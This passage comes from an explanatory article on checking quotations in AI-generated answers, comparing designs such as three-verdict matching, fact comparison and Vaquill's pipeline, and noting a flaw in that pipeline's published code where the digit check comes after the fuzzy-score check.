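A check can leave some candidates for a person to judge. Eve's *Quote Verification* describes a tool for lawyers that looks for an answer's quotes in the case documents and gives one of three results. Green means the quote matches word for word. Yellow means the tool found a similar passage, which the lawyer can open with a click. "Not found" means the lawyer should check the quote by hand.

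All four variants of the committee sentence would probably be yellow. This is better than accepting them all, as a fuzzy match with a threshold of 0.9 would, and better than rejecting the scan without explanation. But the scanning error and the wrong dose would get the same label, so the lawyer would still have to notice the difference. The tool would help more if it showed the two passages side by side with the changed words highlighted.

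Eve doesn't check quotes shorter than 20 characters, because short phrases can occur in several places. That rule excludes "15 mg dose", which has ten characters, even though a phrase that short can contain the most important fact in an answer. If the answer names the document and page, Eve could check a short quote there. Eve searches all the documents the lawyer has provided, so a green result doesn't show that the quote comes from the document the answer names.

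A third verdict can create a lot of work. In the hospital example, pharmacists would have to review almost 8,700 near matches to find the 200 altered quotations. At one minute each, that would take about 145 hours.

Combining the three verdicts with a comparison of the facts reduces this work. The program can accept differences that look like ordinary scanning errors, reject clear changes to a number or negation, and send only the rest to a person. It should show that person the most suspicious cases first. In the hospital example, a reviewer who started with the 249 quotations where one digit had replaced another would find all 200 errors in about four hours.

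The developer also has to decide what happens to an answer when one of its quotes fails. Vaquill's *How to Verify an AI's Citations in Code, Not With Another Model* reports that the legal-software company at first withdrew any answer with a failed quote. This discarded correct answers in about 10 to 12% of cases, often because of a spare quote that the reader would never have seen. The company now keeps an answer if at least one quote passes and no failed quote appears in the answer's text. This avoids many false rejects, but one verified quote may support only one of several claims in the answer.

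### How the designs compare

| Design | What it wrongly accepts | What it wrongly rejects | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing facts by type | Changes that are on no list, such as "may" to "must" | Damaged units and names, some rounded numbers | Rules and lists for numbers, units, dates, names and negations |
| Weighted edits | Wrong digits that the scanner often confuses | Rare scanning errors | Error rates for the OCR program |
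| Sets of numbers | Dropped negations, swapped numbers | Short extracts, numbers in another form | A program that finds and converts numbers |
| Severity scores | Errors that nobody thought to test | A few benign variations | A policy, error detectors and many test cases |
| Copying by a program | Misleading extracts, false claims around the quote | Almost nothing | A model that works from numbered passages |
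| Three verdicts | Errors that the reviewer overlooks | Few faithful quotes outright, but many need review | People with time and access to the originals |

Most of these designs can work together, but the order of the steps matters. Vaquill's system first checks that each reference exists, then normalises the text and looks for each quote in the named passage, and finally sends doubtful claims to a language model. Vaquill sends any claim with a digit to the model, because wrong numbers do so much harm.

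Vaquill's published code doesn't quite follow this rule. It skips any claim whose fuzzy score is high enough to count as nearly verbatim before it tests for digits. If a contract has a limit of 12 million and the answer repeats the sentence with 1.2 million, the extra decimal point hardly lowers the score, so the claim may never reach the model. Vaquill gives this error as an example of what the model should catch. The published code is a simplified version, so the company's own system may handle it correctly. Testing for digits before looking at the score would fix the problem, though the model would then have more claims to check.
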